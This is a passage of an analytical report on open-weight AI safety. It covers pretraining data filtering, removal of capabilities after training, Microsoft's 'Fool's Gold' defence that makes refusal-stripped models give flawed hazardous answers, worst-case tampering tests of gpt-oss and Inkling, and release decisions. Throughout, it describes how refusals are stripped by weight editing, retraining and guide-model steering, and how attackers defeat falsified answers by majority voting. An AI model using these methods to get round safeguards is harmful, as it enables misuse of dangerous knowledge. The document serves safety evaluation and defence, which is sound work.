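In a later study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and the models lost less of their knowledge of biology as a result. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about a 30th. Both methods worked better on larger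 models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same trend when filtering viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though one might expect a model that knows nothing about a subject to be bad at recognising which questions to refuse.

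In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a less encouraging result. They removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After only 100,000 tokens, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The models trained by O'Brien and colleagues had withstood about 3,000 times as much text. Most of this difference is probably due to the tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models about specific facts, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little data. The number of tokens a filter withstands therefore means little unless the test is also specified.

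Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder by adding gradient ascent throughout pretraining, whereas Zhao and colleagues had applied it to a finished Llama 2 model with little success. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one that lowered the probability the model gave to some of the removed medical documents. Catching up with the unfiltered model then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may continue to grow with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

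### Removing a capability after training

Filtering requires the developer to know what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model would rather delete it. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a paper from the AI company Reflection, Proud and Fram (2026) tested whether any existing method could remove one capability, withstand fine-tuning and weight editing, and leave similar skills intact. They tried to remove harmless targets, such as geography facts and the programming language Perl, from models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method met all three requirements.

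A model can learn to refuse questions and still retain the answers. In one experiment, an 8B model had learned to refuse all 159 test questions about geography. The researchers had a much weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the 8B model whether each was right. When the correct answer was among the suggestions, the 8B model picked it 90.8% of the time, close to the original model's 96.2%. This does not show that an attacker would gain much, because over all the questions, taking the weak model's most common suggestion worked about as well.

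Stronger edits to the model's internal activity similarly made it worse at ranking the right completion of a sentence, but the model still identified every true answer in yes-or-no form. All 24 versions of this edit also did too much damage elsewhere.

Programming skill was hard to remove by a controlled amount. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. In repeated runs, such edits often damaged the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough of its skill in Perl. When only a single layer was edited, the decline was gradual and could be stopped cleanly in all five runs. But after training on eight examples, all five models recovered at least half of what they had lost.

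Proud and Fram also found that rounding can make tests misleading. Developers usually train a model with high-precision numbers and release it with lower-precision ones, which erases very small changes. In the weakest attack, 82% of the recovered Perl ability vanished when the researchers evaluated the model at the lower precision. Somewhat stronger attacks kept nearly all their gains, so a developer who tests only a weak attack could wrongly conclude that rounding is a defence.

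They conclude that removing dangerous knowledge after training is not enough on its own to justify an open-weight release today. Their targets were all smaller and simpler than a real weapons-related task, which might be easier or harder to remove.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of leaving data out

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. The model builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and adds much more training. As that training grew, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in two later stages of training, mid-training (which follows the main pretraining run) and reinforcement learning on tasks. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

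Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
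| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The additional training raised the score by 57 points, and leaving out the security material reduced that gain by less than 10 points. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so improvements in general ability far outweighed the effect of the filtering.

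This makes sense because exploiting a flaw in code requires understanding what the code does and reasoning about how it could go wrong, and good programmers need the same skills to fix it. Biology may be different. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay by another developer of open-weight models, argues that much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model is unlikely to infer. It also warns that a capable model may be able to work out what the developer removed through general reasoning. Nobody has tested this for biology near Kimi's scale, since the largest language model in the filtering studies above had 6.9 billion parameters.

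Kimi is also only a partial test of filtering, because Moonshot acted after K3's original pretraining, which had presumably included plenty of writing about security. A model that had never seen such text might have scored lower. Moonshot wanted only to keep its release from extending what freely available models can do, and its intervention did lower K3's score from above DeepSeek's to below it.

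### Giving wrong answers once refusals are gone

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than keep their models ignorant of dangerous biology, by training them on false information about it. This did not work, and the false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject in general.

In *Fool's Gold*, a Microsoft paper on chemical and biological hazards, Russinovich (2026) had more success by leaving the knowledge in place and training models to apply it incorrectly. The released model refuses as usual, but if someone edits its weights to remove refusals, it tends to give confident answers with a critical detail wrong.

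The training simulates weight editing on the model. With the edit simulated, the model learns to write answers in which one essential detail, such as a quantity or a temperature, is false. Without it, the model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones as before. In a second stage, Russinovich sampled answers from the edited model and used preference training to favour flawed answers over usable ones.

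A control experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that the simulation is essential. A model trained with the simulation gave the phrase an average probability of 0.5% before an attack and almost 100% afterwards. For a model trained on the phrase in the ordinary way, the probability fell from 78% to 0.1%.

Russinovich applied the defence to eight models and then removed their refusals by editing the weights. An automated judge, GPT-4.1, counted an answer as flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The figures are percentages of answers to dangerous requests.

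| Model | Flawed without the defence | Flawed with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13 | 51 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 10 | 51 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 7 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 86 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19 | 90 |

The 9B model failed the study's standard of at least 40%. For the other seven, the range of 51% to 90% overstates what the defence added, because undefended models also make mistakes. An expert who re-marked a sample of the answers found that the judge had missed 17 of 22 flawed answers from undefended models, but only 6 of 39 from defended ones. A rough correction for the judge's errors halves the estimated effect, though it remains positive on the audited models that had met the standard.

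### Attackers who can check

If a model is wrong half the time, the defence depends on whether an attacker can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Russinovich tested an attacker who asks for 64 answers and takes the most common value for each critical detail. This works if the correct value is more common than any single wrong value. For example, if 40% of answers get a detail right and the rest are spread over ten wrong values, the attacker picks the correct value, but if the other 60% all give the same wrong value, the attacker picks that instead.

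On the 27B Qwen3.5 model, voting produced a fully usable procedure for 15 of 24 requests, so the defence largely failed against a patient attacker. On Qwen3 14B, voting did so for only 2 of 24 requests, or 10 of 24 if the attacker could also verify every suggested detail. Checking could not recover about a fifth of the correct details, because they never appeared in any of the 64 answers.

An attacker with another source of information does better. When Russinovich fine-tuned the edited 14B model on answers from a different unrestricted model, the share of flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. The fine-tuned model still stated only 38% of the critical details correctly, compared with 53% for an edited model that had never had the defence. The defence is therefore most useful against people who know little about the subject and have no better source. A second capable model without the defence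 would be such a source. A developer also cannot apply the defence to a model whose original version is already public.

### Would steering trigger the false answers?

Nobody has tested Fool's Gold against a guide pair, but the closest evidence suggests that steering would not trigger it. When Russinovich bypassed the 14B model's refusals by rewording requests, without modifying the weights, only 19% of its answers were flawed, about the same as for the original model. The defence is designed to stay inactive while the weights are unmodified, because false answers could otherwise reach ordinary users. A guide also leaves the large model's weights unchanged, so it does not make the change that triggers the defence.

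The source of the guide might matter, though. If a developer gave the same defence to a small model and an attacker made the guide by editing out that model's refusals, the guide would favour false details, and some could carry over to the large model. The large model might still override many of them with correct ones, because a guide has most of its influence at the start of an answer.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance did trigger the behaviour. It removed the 14B model's refusals, but more than half of the answers were flawed. So the defence covers more than the edit used in training, but not methods that leave the weights unchanged.

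### What honest users lose

| Approach | What is left when refusals are gone | What restores the rest | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | General skill without the specific facts | Documents in the prompt, or enough fine-tuning on them | The model knows less about the whole subject |
| Removing knowledge after training | Often most of the knowledge | Different questions, or a few examples | Damage to similar skills |
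| Falsifying answers | Fluent answers, many of them wrong | Repeated sampling, checking or an outside source | Modified copies become unreliable |

Filtering removes less useful knowledge when a developer can define the danger narrowly. Filtering out medicine as a whole made Rathi and Radford's chat model about ten times less likely to answer common health questions correctly. Few people would miss a narrow set of facts about dangerous viruses, but vaccine researchers might. A filtered model can still be useful to these specialists because they can give it the papers they are working from, although an attacker can supply missing information in the same way.

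Fool's Gold has little effect on people who use the released model without modifying it. Maths scores hardly changed, and correct answers to questions about ordinary laboratory protocols became about one percentage point less likely on average. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which gave specific wrong values about five percentage points more often even before any tampering.

The larger risk falls on people who use modified copies, including security testers who remove refusals for authorised work and anyone who downloads an altered model without knowing its history. The errors also spread to kinds of harmful request not used in training, where 41% of the edited 14B model's answers were flawed, compared with 8% without the defence. A wrong procedure may still be dangerous. Russinovich judged that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might increase the danger, compared with 1.3% of the naturally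 flawed outputs from undefended models. Microsoft has not released any of the defended models, and Russinovich says safe use would need closer supervision of the false answers and a clear warning to users.

Safety researchers would also have a problem, because they remove refusals to find out what a model can do. The edited models score as well on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge as they did before the edit, and a program that checks only for compliance counts nearly all their answers as successes. But a test of written procedures would make them look much less capable than they are. Outside evaluators would need the developer's original model, without the defence, to measure what the model knows.

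## Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

A test of a model's released version mostly measures its refusals. If a developer asks a new open-weight model 100 questions about dangerous biology and it declines 98 of them, the developer learns that the refusal training worked, but almost nothing about how the model would answer if someone removed the refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* similarly argues that nobody can observe uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone planning harm, until the guardrails have failed.

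Worst-case testing therefore begins with an evaluator removing the model's refusals under controlled conditions. The evaluator then measures the model's dangerous abilities and compares the scores with those of models that people can already use. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of programs for such tests, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. One would expect this if refusal training keeps the visible score near zero at every size while the underlying ability grows.

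### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability on tests such as a graduate-level science exam. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The biology version trained with specialist data and a web browser, and the cybersecurity version practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. This second stage makes the test much more demanding because it accounts for the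 possibility that a real attacker would also train the model to be better at a harmful task.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

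| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

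On the long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. An ordinary safety test would have missed this ability. But on finding errors in protocols, the retrained version scored below a strong expert's 54%, even though some of its training targeted that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

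The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. These results are for a 2025 model and don't apply to newer ones.

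The study also let OpenAI check its data filtering. The company had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but not for its closed model o4-mini. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini. Halving the data therefore seems to have had little effect, which fits with O'Brien and colleagues' better results from a much stricter filter.

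Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The team did not retrain the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated their worst-case abilities and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

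METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight. One recommendation was to report how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would put a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with o3, but they cannot check OpenAI's claim that both were below the threshold.

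### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, on 15 July 2026. The company tested the model for dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, misuse as an agent, and responses to harmful requests in 17 languages, including some with images or audio. It also tested harmless requests that resembled many of the harmful ones, to check that the model did not refuse those too.

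Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

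The company then trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran its tests of dangerous abilities on them. These versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines reports the same result for Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model it released two weeks later.

This evidence is useful but weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the versions to comply, which corresponds to OpenAI's first stage, but doesn't describe trying to make them better at biology or hacking. The company tested the compliant versions itself and reports its conclusions without scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was.

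The conclusion is still plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model at the time. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of tasks in a computer terminal, while GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, scored 82.7%. This is only indirect support, because a model with weaker general ability could still be more capable in one dangerous subject.

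### Most developers report no such tests

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for leading open-weight models from ten organisations, which they chose by number of downloads as of October 2025. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI's report described tests of what happens after tampering. The other nine reports came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, NVIDIA, IBM, Microsoft, LG, Z.AI and the group behind the LLaDA model.

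Casper and colleagues point out that developers may run tests without reporting them, and their survey predates Inkling. Expectations may also be changing. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 was one of the nine that didn't mention tampering tests. In November 2026, Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, who call worst-case tests necessary before an open-weight release.

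A developer who wanted to follow that advice would find no standard method. Casper and colleagues describe several unresolved problems:

- Evaluators don't agree on which kinds of tampering to include, and a model that resists one kind may give way to another.
- Small changes to the training settings can make an attack succeed or fail, and nobody can afford to try every combination.
- Researchers measure resistance in training steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, and these measures can rank the same defences differently.
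- People have published thousands of altered models, far more than anyone has tested.

Most tests so far have relied on retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards against retraining were still brittle when testers changed only the prompt or the model's internal activity. It recommends testing changes to the prompt, the internal activity and the weights. Logit arithmetic is none of these, because it changes the model's output scores after the model has computed them.

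The timing of measurements matters too. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures a model's behaviour throughout harmful retraining, whereas most tests measure it only before and after. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences erode as training continues, scores answers to the same 1,000 requests at every checkpoint. Repeated measurements can reveal a defence that holds for a while and then fails, or a model that becomes dangerous midway and is then so damaged by further training that its final score looks safe.

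A compliant version can also be an unreliable test of what the original model can do. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that existing versions still refused some harmful requests and sometimes expressed regret after answering. Simple training for compliance often caused many of the same problems. Murphy and colleagues had a retrained model that almost never refused but had stopped reasoning. A low score from such a version could easily be the result of bad retraining, even if the original model had a dangerous ability.

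### What a guide could add

Large models are expensive to retrain. Retraining every parameter usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 16 terabytes for Inkling. Running Inkling takes about 2 terabytes, or 600 gigabytes in compressed form. Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large, and Forkast reports that its download alone is about 1.56 terabytes. Many outside evaluators could rent the hardware to run such a model for a few days but could not afford to retrain it fully.

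A guide pair would let developers test the large model without retraining it. The pair consists of a compliant version of a small model and the ordinary version, so a developer that tests models in several sizes may already have one. Thinking Machines had both versions of Inkling-Small. Each takes at least 180 gigabytes in compressed form, so the pair and a compressed Inkling would need about 960 gigabytes, less than half of what Inkling needs uncompressed. If the models share a vocabulary, the company could have steered Inkling without further training. Each token would take nearly 60% more computation, since Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time and the two small models use 12 billion each. For a test of a few thousand questions, the extra computation would be minor.

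Like using a guide, weight editing takes little compute, and some forms of fine-tuning save memory by training only a small set of added parameters. A guide is most useful as a second method because it fails for different reasons. For example, it probably would not trigger the false answers that Russinovich trained models to give after weight editing.

A guide could also help outside evaluators who don't have the weights. Before release, a developer could give them the model's full logits and control over each token, so they could steer it from their own machines. The developer would not have to share the weights or create an unrestricted copy that someone might steal, but the evaluators would still have to protect the small compliant model.

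Steering would replace only part of a full worst-case test. A refusal guide changes whether the model answers, while OpenAI's second stage also tried to make the model more capable. On the gpt-oss cybersecurity tests, where the model refused nothing, such a guide would have had almost no effect. The best evidence that steering can reveal a large model's ability is the test by Lu and colleagues on models that refused maths, but their guide pair was unusually well matched to its target.

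### Reading four scores together

To interpret a steered model's score, an evaluator needs three others: those of the large model as released, the compliant small guide alone, and the large model after direct retraining. Suppose a developer has trained a large model to refuse chess problems, and an evaluator wants to know how well it can solve them. The invented scores below show the percentage of problems solved.

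| Large model as released | Guide alone | Steered large model | Retrained large model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 69 | 71 | Steering recovers nearly all of the large model's ability |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 71 | Steering gets answers but loses much of the ability |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 43 | The large model plays little better than the guide |
| 2 | 40 | 11 | 71 | Steering fails to overcome the refusals |
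| 2 | 40 | 69 | 48 | Retraining damaged the large model |
| 68 | 40 | 69 | 70 | The large model had few refusals to remove |

Evaluators who ignore the guide's own score often overestimate how much ability the large model's refusals concealed. If steering raises the large model's score from 2 to 42, but anyone could get 40 from the small model alone, only two points are evidence of extra ability in the large model.

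The retrained model's score is just as important. If the first three scores are 2, 40 and 42, the evaluator can't tell without this fourth score whether the large model is much more capable than the guide or only slightly more capable. A developer might publish the weights believing that they add 2 points to the guide's score, when they actually add 31.

The fourth score is hardest to get for the very large models for which a guide is attractive. One solution is to measure all four scores on a medium-sized model from the same family. If that model scores 54 with steering and 60 with retraining, steering reaches 90% of the retrained score. A steered score of 69 on the largest model would then suggest a true ability of about 77. This assumes that steering works equally well at both sizes, which it did not in the proxy-tuning maths tests. A weight-edited version of the largest model would give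 a second estimate.

All four models need the same questions, tools and length limits. The evaluator should count unanswered problems as wrong and report refusals separately, to avoid the misleading negative taxes in the maths test. More questions also make the comparison more precise. With 100 problems per model, the difference between scores of 69 and 71 has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With 1,000 problems, the margin is about 4 points. Tests of dangerous abilities often have far fewer questions. OpenAI's test on unpublished protocols compared models with experts on 52 questions.

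The evaluator then has to compare the new model's highest credible score with the scores of existing models, after removing their refusals too. Otherwise, the new model could seem much more dangerous than an older one only because the older one was still refusing.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Let s(a) be a model's score on a dangerous task under attack a. An evaluator can measure only the highest score among the attacks tried, but the risk depends on the highest score among all possible attacks. Apart from random error in the scores,

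max s(a) over attacks tried ≤ max s(a) over all possible attacks

Trying another attack can raise the left-hand side but never lower it. One verified high score is enough to show that the model has the ability. A low score may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right attack. Tse and colleagues say tampering tests give tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests. That is reasonable for attacks weaker than those tested, but no test can set an upper bound for stronger, untried attacks.

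In the steering experiments on gpt-oss-120b, for example, a test using only plain logit arithmetic would have missed what Lu and colleagues achieved by changing the rule.

Better guides can also appear after release. Inkling-Small came out 15 days after Inkling, and a smaller model from the same developer is a natural starting point for a guide. Other developers' models may become useful too, since byte-level methods can combine models with different vocabularies. A developer can't test against a guide that doesn't exist yet, or against every rule researchers may invent for combining models.

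The cost of an attack can also fall, and for small models it is already low. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps of retraining that O'Brien and colleagues used probably cost about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of defeating a safeguard grows with model size. Someone with a harmless purpose might also do the expensive retraining. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open-weight model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider that case.

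A failed attack provides some information if the evaluator reports how much effort went into it. If a skilled team spends months and millions of dollars without success, a lone attacker with a rented server will probably fail too, at least for a while. The evidence is stronger if steering, weight editing and direct retraining all produce models that answer willingly but score equally badly. In that case the original model probably lacks the ability, just as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data seemed to lack dangerous biological knowledge. If only the steered model scores badly, the guide is the more likely cause.

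## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer has to decide whether to release a model's weights before anyone knows which attacks people will use on it. Nobody can reverse a release, and the evidence on refusals indicates that somebody can probably remove them from any model whose weights are public. The decision should therefore depend on what the model can do without its refusals. This argument is broadly sound, but each part needs some qualification.

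### Nobody can take the weights back

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterward. Waiting therefore keeps both options available, but nobody gets the benefits of the open model in the meantime.

Some invented numbers show how these compare. Suppose an open release would bring benefits worth 1 unit a month for two years. Suppose also that there is a probability p that the model has a hidden dangerous ability, which would cause harm worth 100 units if the developer published it. Three more months of testing would reveal the ability for certain. The expected values are

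publish now: 24 − 100p

test first: 21(1 − p)

Testing first is better if p is above about 3.8%. If the tests would catch the ability only half the time, that threshold rises to about 7.6%. The fact that publishing the weights can't be undone is therefore a good reason to wait only if the developer is likely to learn something by waiting.

Some of the danger from a published model fades with time. Defenders fix the software flaws it can find, and people with harmful aims move on to newer models. But those people can also combine the old model with better tools, including guide models trained years later, so a developer can't count on the danger fading.

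### Someone will remove the refusals

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. Most ordinary users could not remove a large model's refusals themselves, but this gives little protection because a professional team can remove them once and publish the modified model for everyone else.

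A particular model's safeguards may still last for a while. Some models resisted the standard form of weight editing, and the largest ones need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues think most of the misuse risk from the largest models comes from well-resourced groups. Refusals also still work for the many people who run a model unmodified, and they prevent some accidents. A developer should still train a model to refuse, but should not count on those refusals when deciding whether to publish the weights. Thinking Machines takes the same view of its own models.

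### What is left without them

After removing a model's refusals, a skilled group could also retrain it on specialist material and connect it to search and laboratory software. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the most that such a group could do with the weights. They conclude that an ability could be acceptable in a hosted model but unacceptable in an open-weight one, because the company hosting a model can monitor its use and close accounts.

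Even a good estimate of ability doesn't settle how much harm would follow. Tse and colleagues also consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and how well society can cope. For example, the same biological knowledge is less dangerous if companies that make DNA to order check every order for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement without giving a formula, which is realistic, but two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

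### Whether steering changes the argument

Guide models mostly strengthen the argument. The conclusion would be the same without logit arithmetic, because retraining and weight editing already remove most refusals from most open-weight models.

Steering matters more when a developer claims that outsiders can't remove its model's safeguards, for example because the model is too large for them to retrain or because it is protected against retraining and weight editing. Steering doesn't change the large model's weights, so neither claim rules it out. Until someone has tested such a protection against a guide model, it is weak grounds for publishing the weights, which can't be undone.

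On the other hand, if thorough tests show that a model is harmless without its refusals, the fact that guide models can remove them is no reason to withhold its weights.

### Judging related models together

Steering changes one part of the decision, because the developer should count a model family as a single release. A small model published today can serve as the guide for a larger model released in the same family next year, and by then nobody can withdraw the small one.

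Suppose that existing open-weight models, with their refusals removed, score up to 50 on a test of some dangerous ability. A developer publishes a small model that scores 40, and later finishes a large model with unusually firm refusals. The large model scores 55 after retraining and weight editing, but 69 with a guide made from the small model. Releasing both models therefore raises the highest available score by 19 points, though judging each release separately would give increases of 0 and 5.

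The order of release doesn't change the total. If the large model came out first, publishing the small one would raise the highest available score from 55 to 69, even though the small model scores only 40. A developer should therefore test each new large model with guides made from every related model that is already public. It should also repeat the large model's tests before publishing a smaller related model. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after changes to a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. They don't list the publication of a related model, but it should prompt new tests too.

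The combined score will often make no difference to the decision. If retraining had already raised the large model's score to 69, the small model would add nothing. The combined score matters mainly when a developer's case for publishing depends on refusals that are hard to remove by other means. Withholding small models in general would still be a poor response, because it would harm ordinary users more than attackers.

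### How much a release adds

Most developers compare a new model with what people can already use. Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If a new model can only do what a dozen free models already do, withholding it protects hardly anyone and deprives potential users of something useful. Tse and colleagues call the added risk of such a model minimal. But they say most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing ones, so a claim that a model adds little risk may have very little evidence behind it.

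How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A new open-weight model may add a lot of risk even if it is no more capable than a closed model that millions of people use, because the closed model's owner still controls how people use it. The owner can also add hidden marks to its output that identify it as machine-made. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave such marks out, which makes large-scale deception harder to trace.

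Comparing a model's abilities with those of other open-weight models is fairer, but it can still miss differences in how easy those abilities are to use. Inkling was no more capable than existing models in dangerous fields, but Thinking Machines did not consider that enough. The company also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A model that runs on a laptop can add risk even if a stronger one is available to people with a server.

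The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to 3 points more than the best one already available. After ten releases, the best score could rise by 30 points without anyone having to justify an increase of more than 3. Two competing developers could reach that total quickly, since each one's release raises the level at which the other may publish. A developer that has the strongest open-weight model can even use its own last release as the comparison.

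Equal increases in ability can also lead to growing increases in harm. If a harmful task has ten stages that must all succeed, and a person with a model's help completes each stage with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability q¹⁰.

| Success at each stage | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Each row adds 5 points per stage, but the increases for the whole task are about 9, 15 and 25 points. Real tasks are not this simple, because people can retry a failed stage and some stages are harder than others. Still, a run of small, harmless increases is not good evidence that the next one will be harmless.

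Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that society also adapts between releases, and that one cautious developer achieves little if its competitors publish anyway. Both points have some force, but if every developer reasons this way, none will ever stop publishing. It makes more sense to keep marginal risk as one test and add a limit that does not move when a competitor publishes. Tse and colleagues combine the two, with fixed "red lines" and a periodic review of how far abilities have risen across releases.

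### What people gain from open weights

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models. In response, dozens of companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights.

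The signatories' economic case is strong. A start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training its own, and can keep the most expensive models for the few tasks that need them. Customers depend less on one supplier, and companies that sell chips, hosting and applications have to compete. Many signatories, such as Nvidia, Amazon and Hugging Face, would benefit from more use of open-weight models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may explain why the letter describes the benefits in much more detail than the risks.

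Published weights have also helped safety research. Thinking Machines observes that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study published weights. Outsiders can also use the weights to check the developer's claims about a model's behavior and to repeat the developer's experiments, although they usually lack the data to repeat the training.

Running a model locally offers privacy and the freedom to adapt it to a neglected language. The model also works without an internet connection, and no company can suddenly withdraw or change it. But this independence makes mistakes harder to correct. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open-weight models, a flaw in one affects all its users, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

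Some of these benefits don't require a public download. A developer can let selected researchers study a model's internal activity under supervision, and hosted fine-tuning provides some of the customisation. Full privacy and independence from a supplier are much harder to provide without publishing the weights. Most of the economic benefits don't depend on publishing the most dangerous models, since uses such as summarising hospital records don't require expert knowledge of weapons.

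### Whether openness helps defenders more

The letter's signatories argue that people who defend computer systems need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They add that closed models are not safe by default, since outsiders can't see how they fail and thieves may steal them. Anthropic did not sign, and in a statement that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but not with the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

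Amodei gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with readily available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In computer security, a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it before anyone exploits it. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't installed them. Thinking Machines considers the overall effect on security uncertain.

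The evidence doesn't settle the question for computer security, and in biology Amodei's worry seems more convincing than the letter's optimism. The need to help defenders doesn't quite justify publishing the weights immediately, because a developer can first give defenders access through a hosted service, so they have some time to prepare. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Defenders who can't send confidential code to another company would still need the weights eventually.

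### Releasing a model in stages

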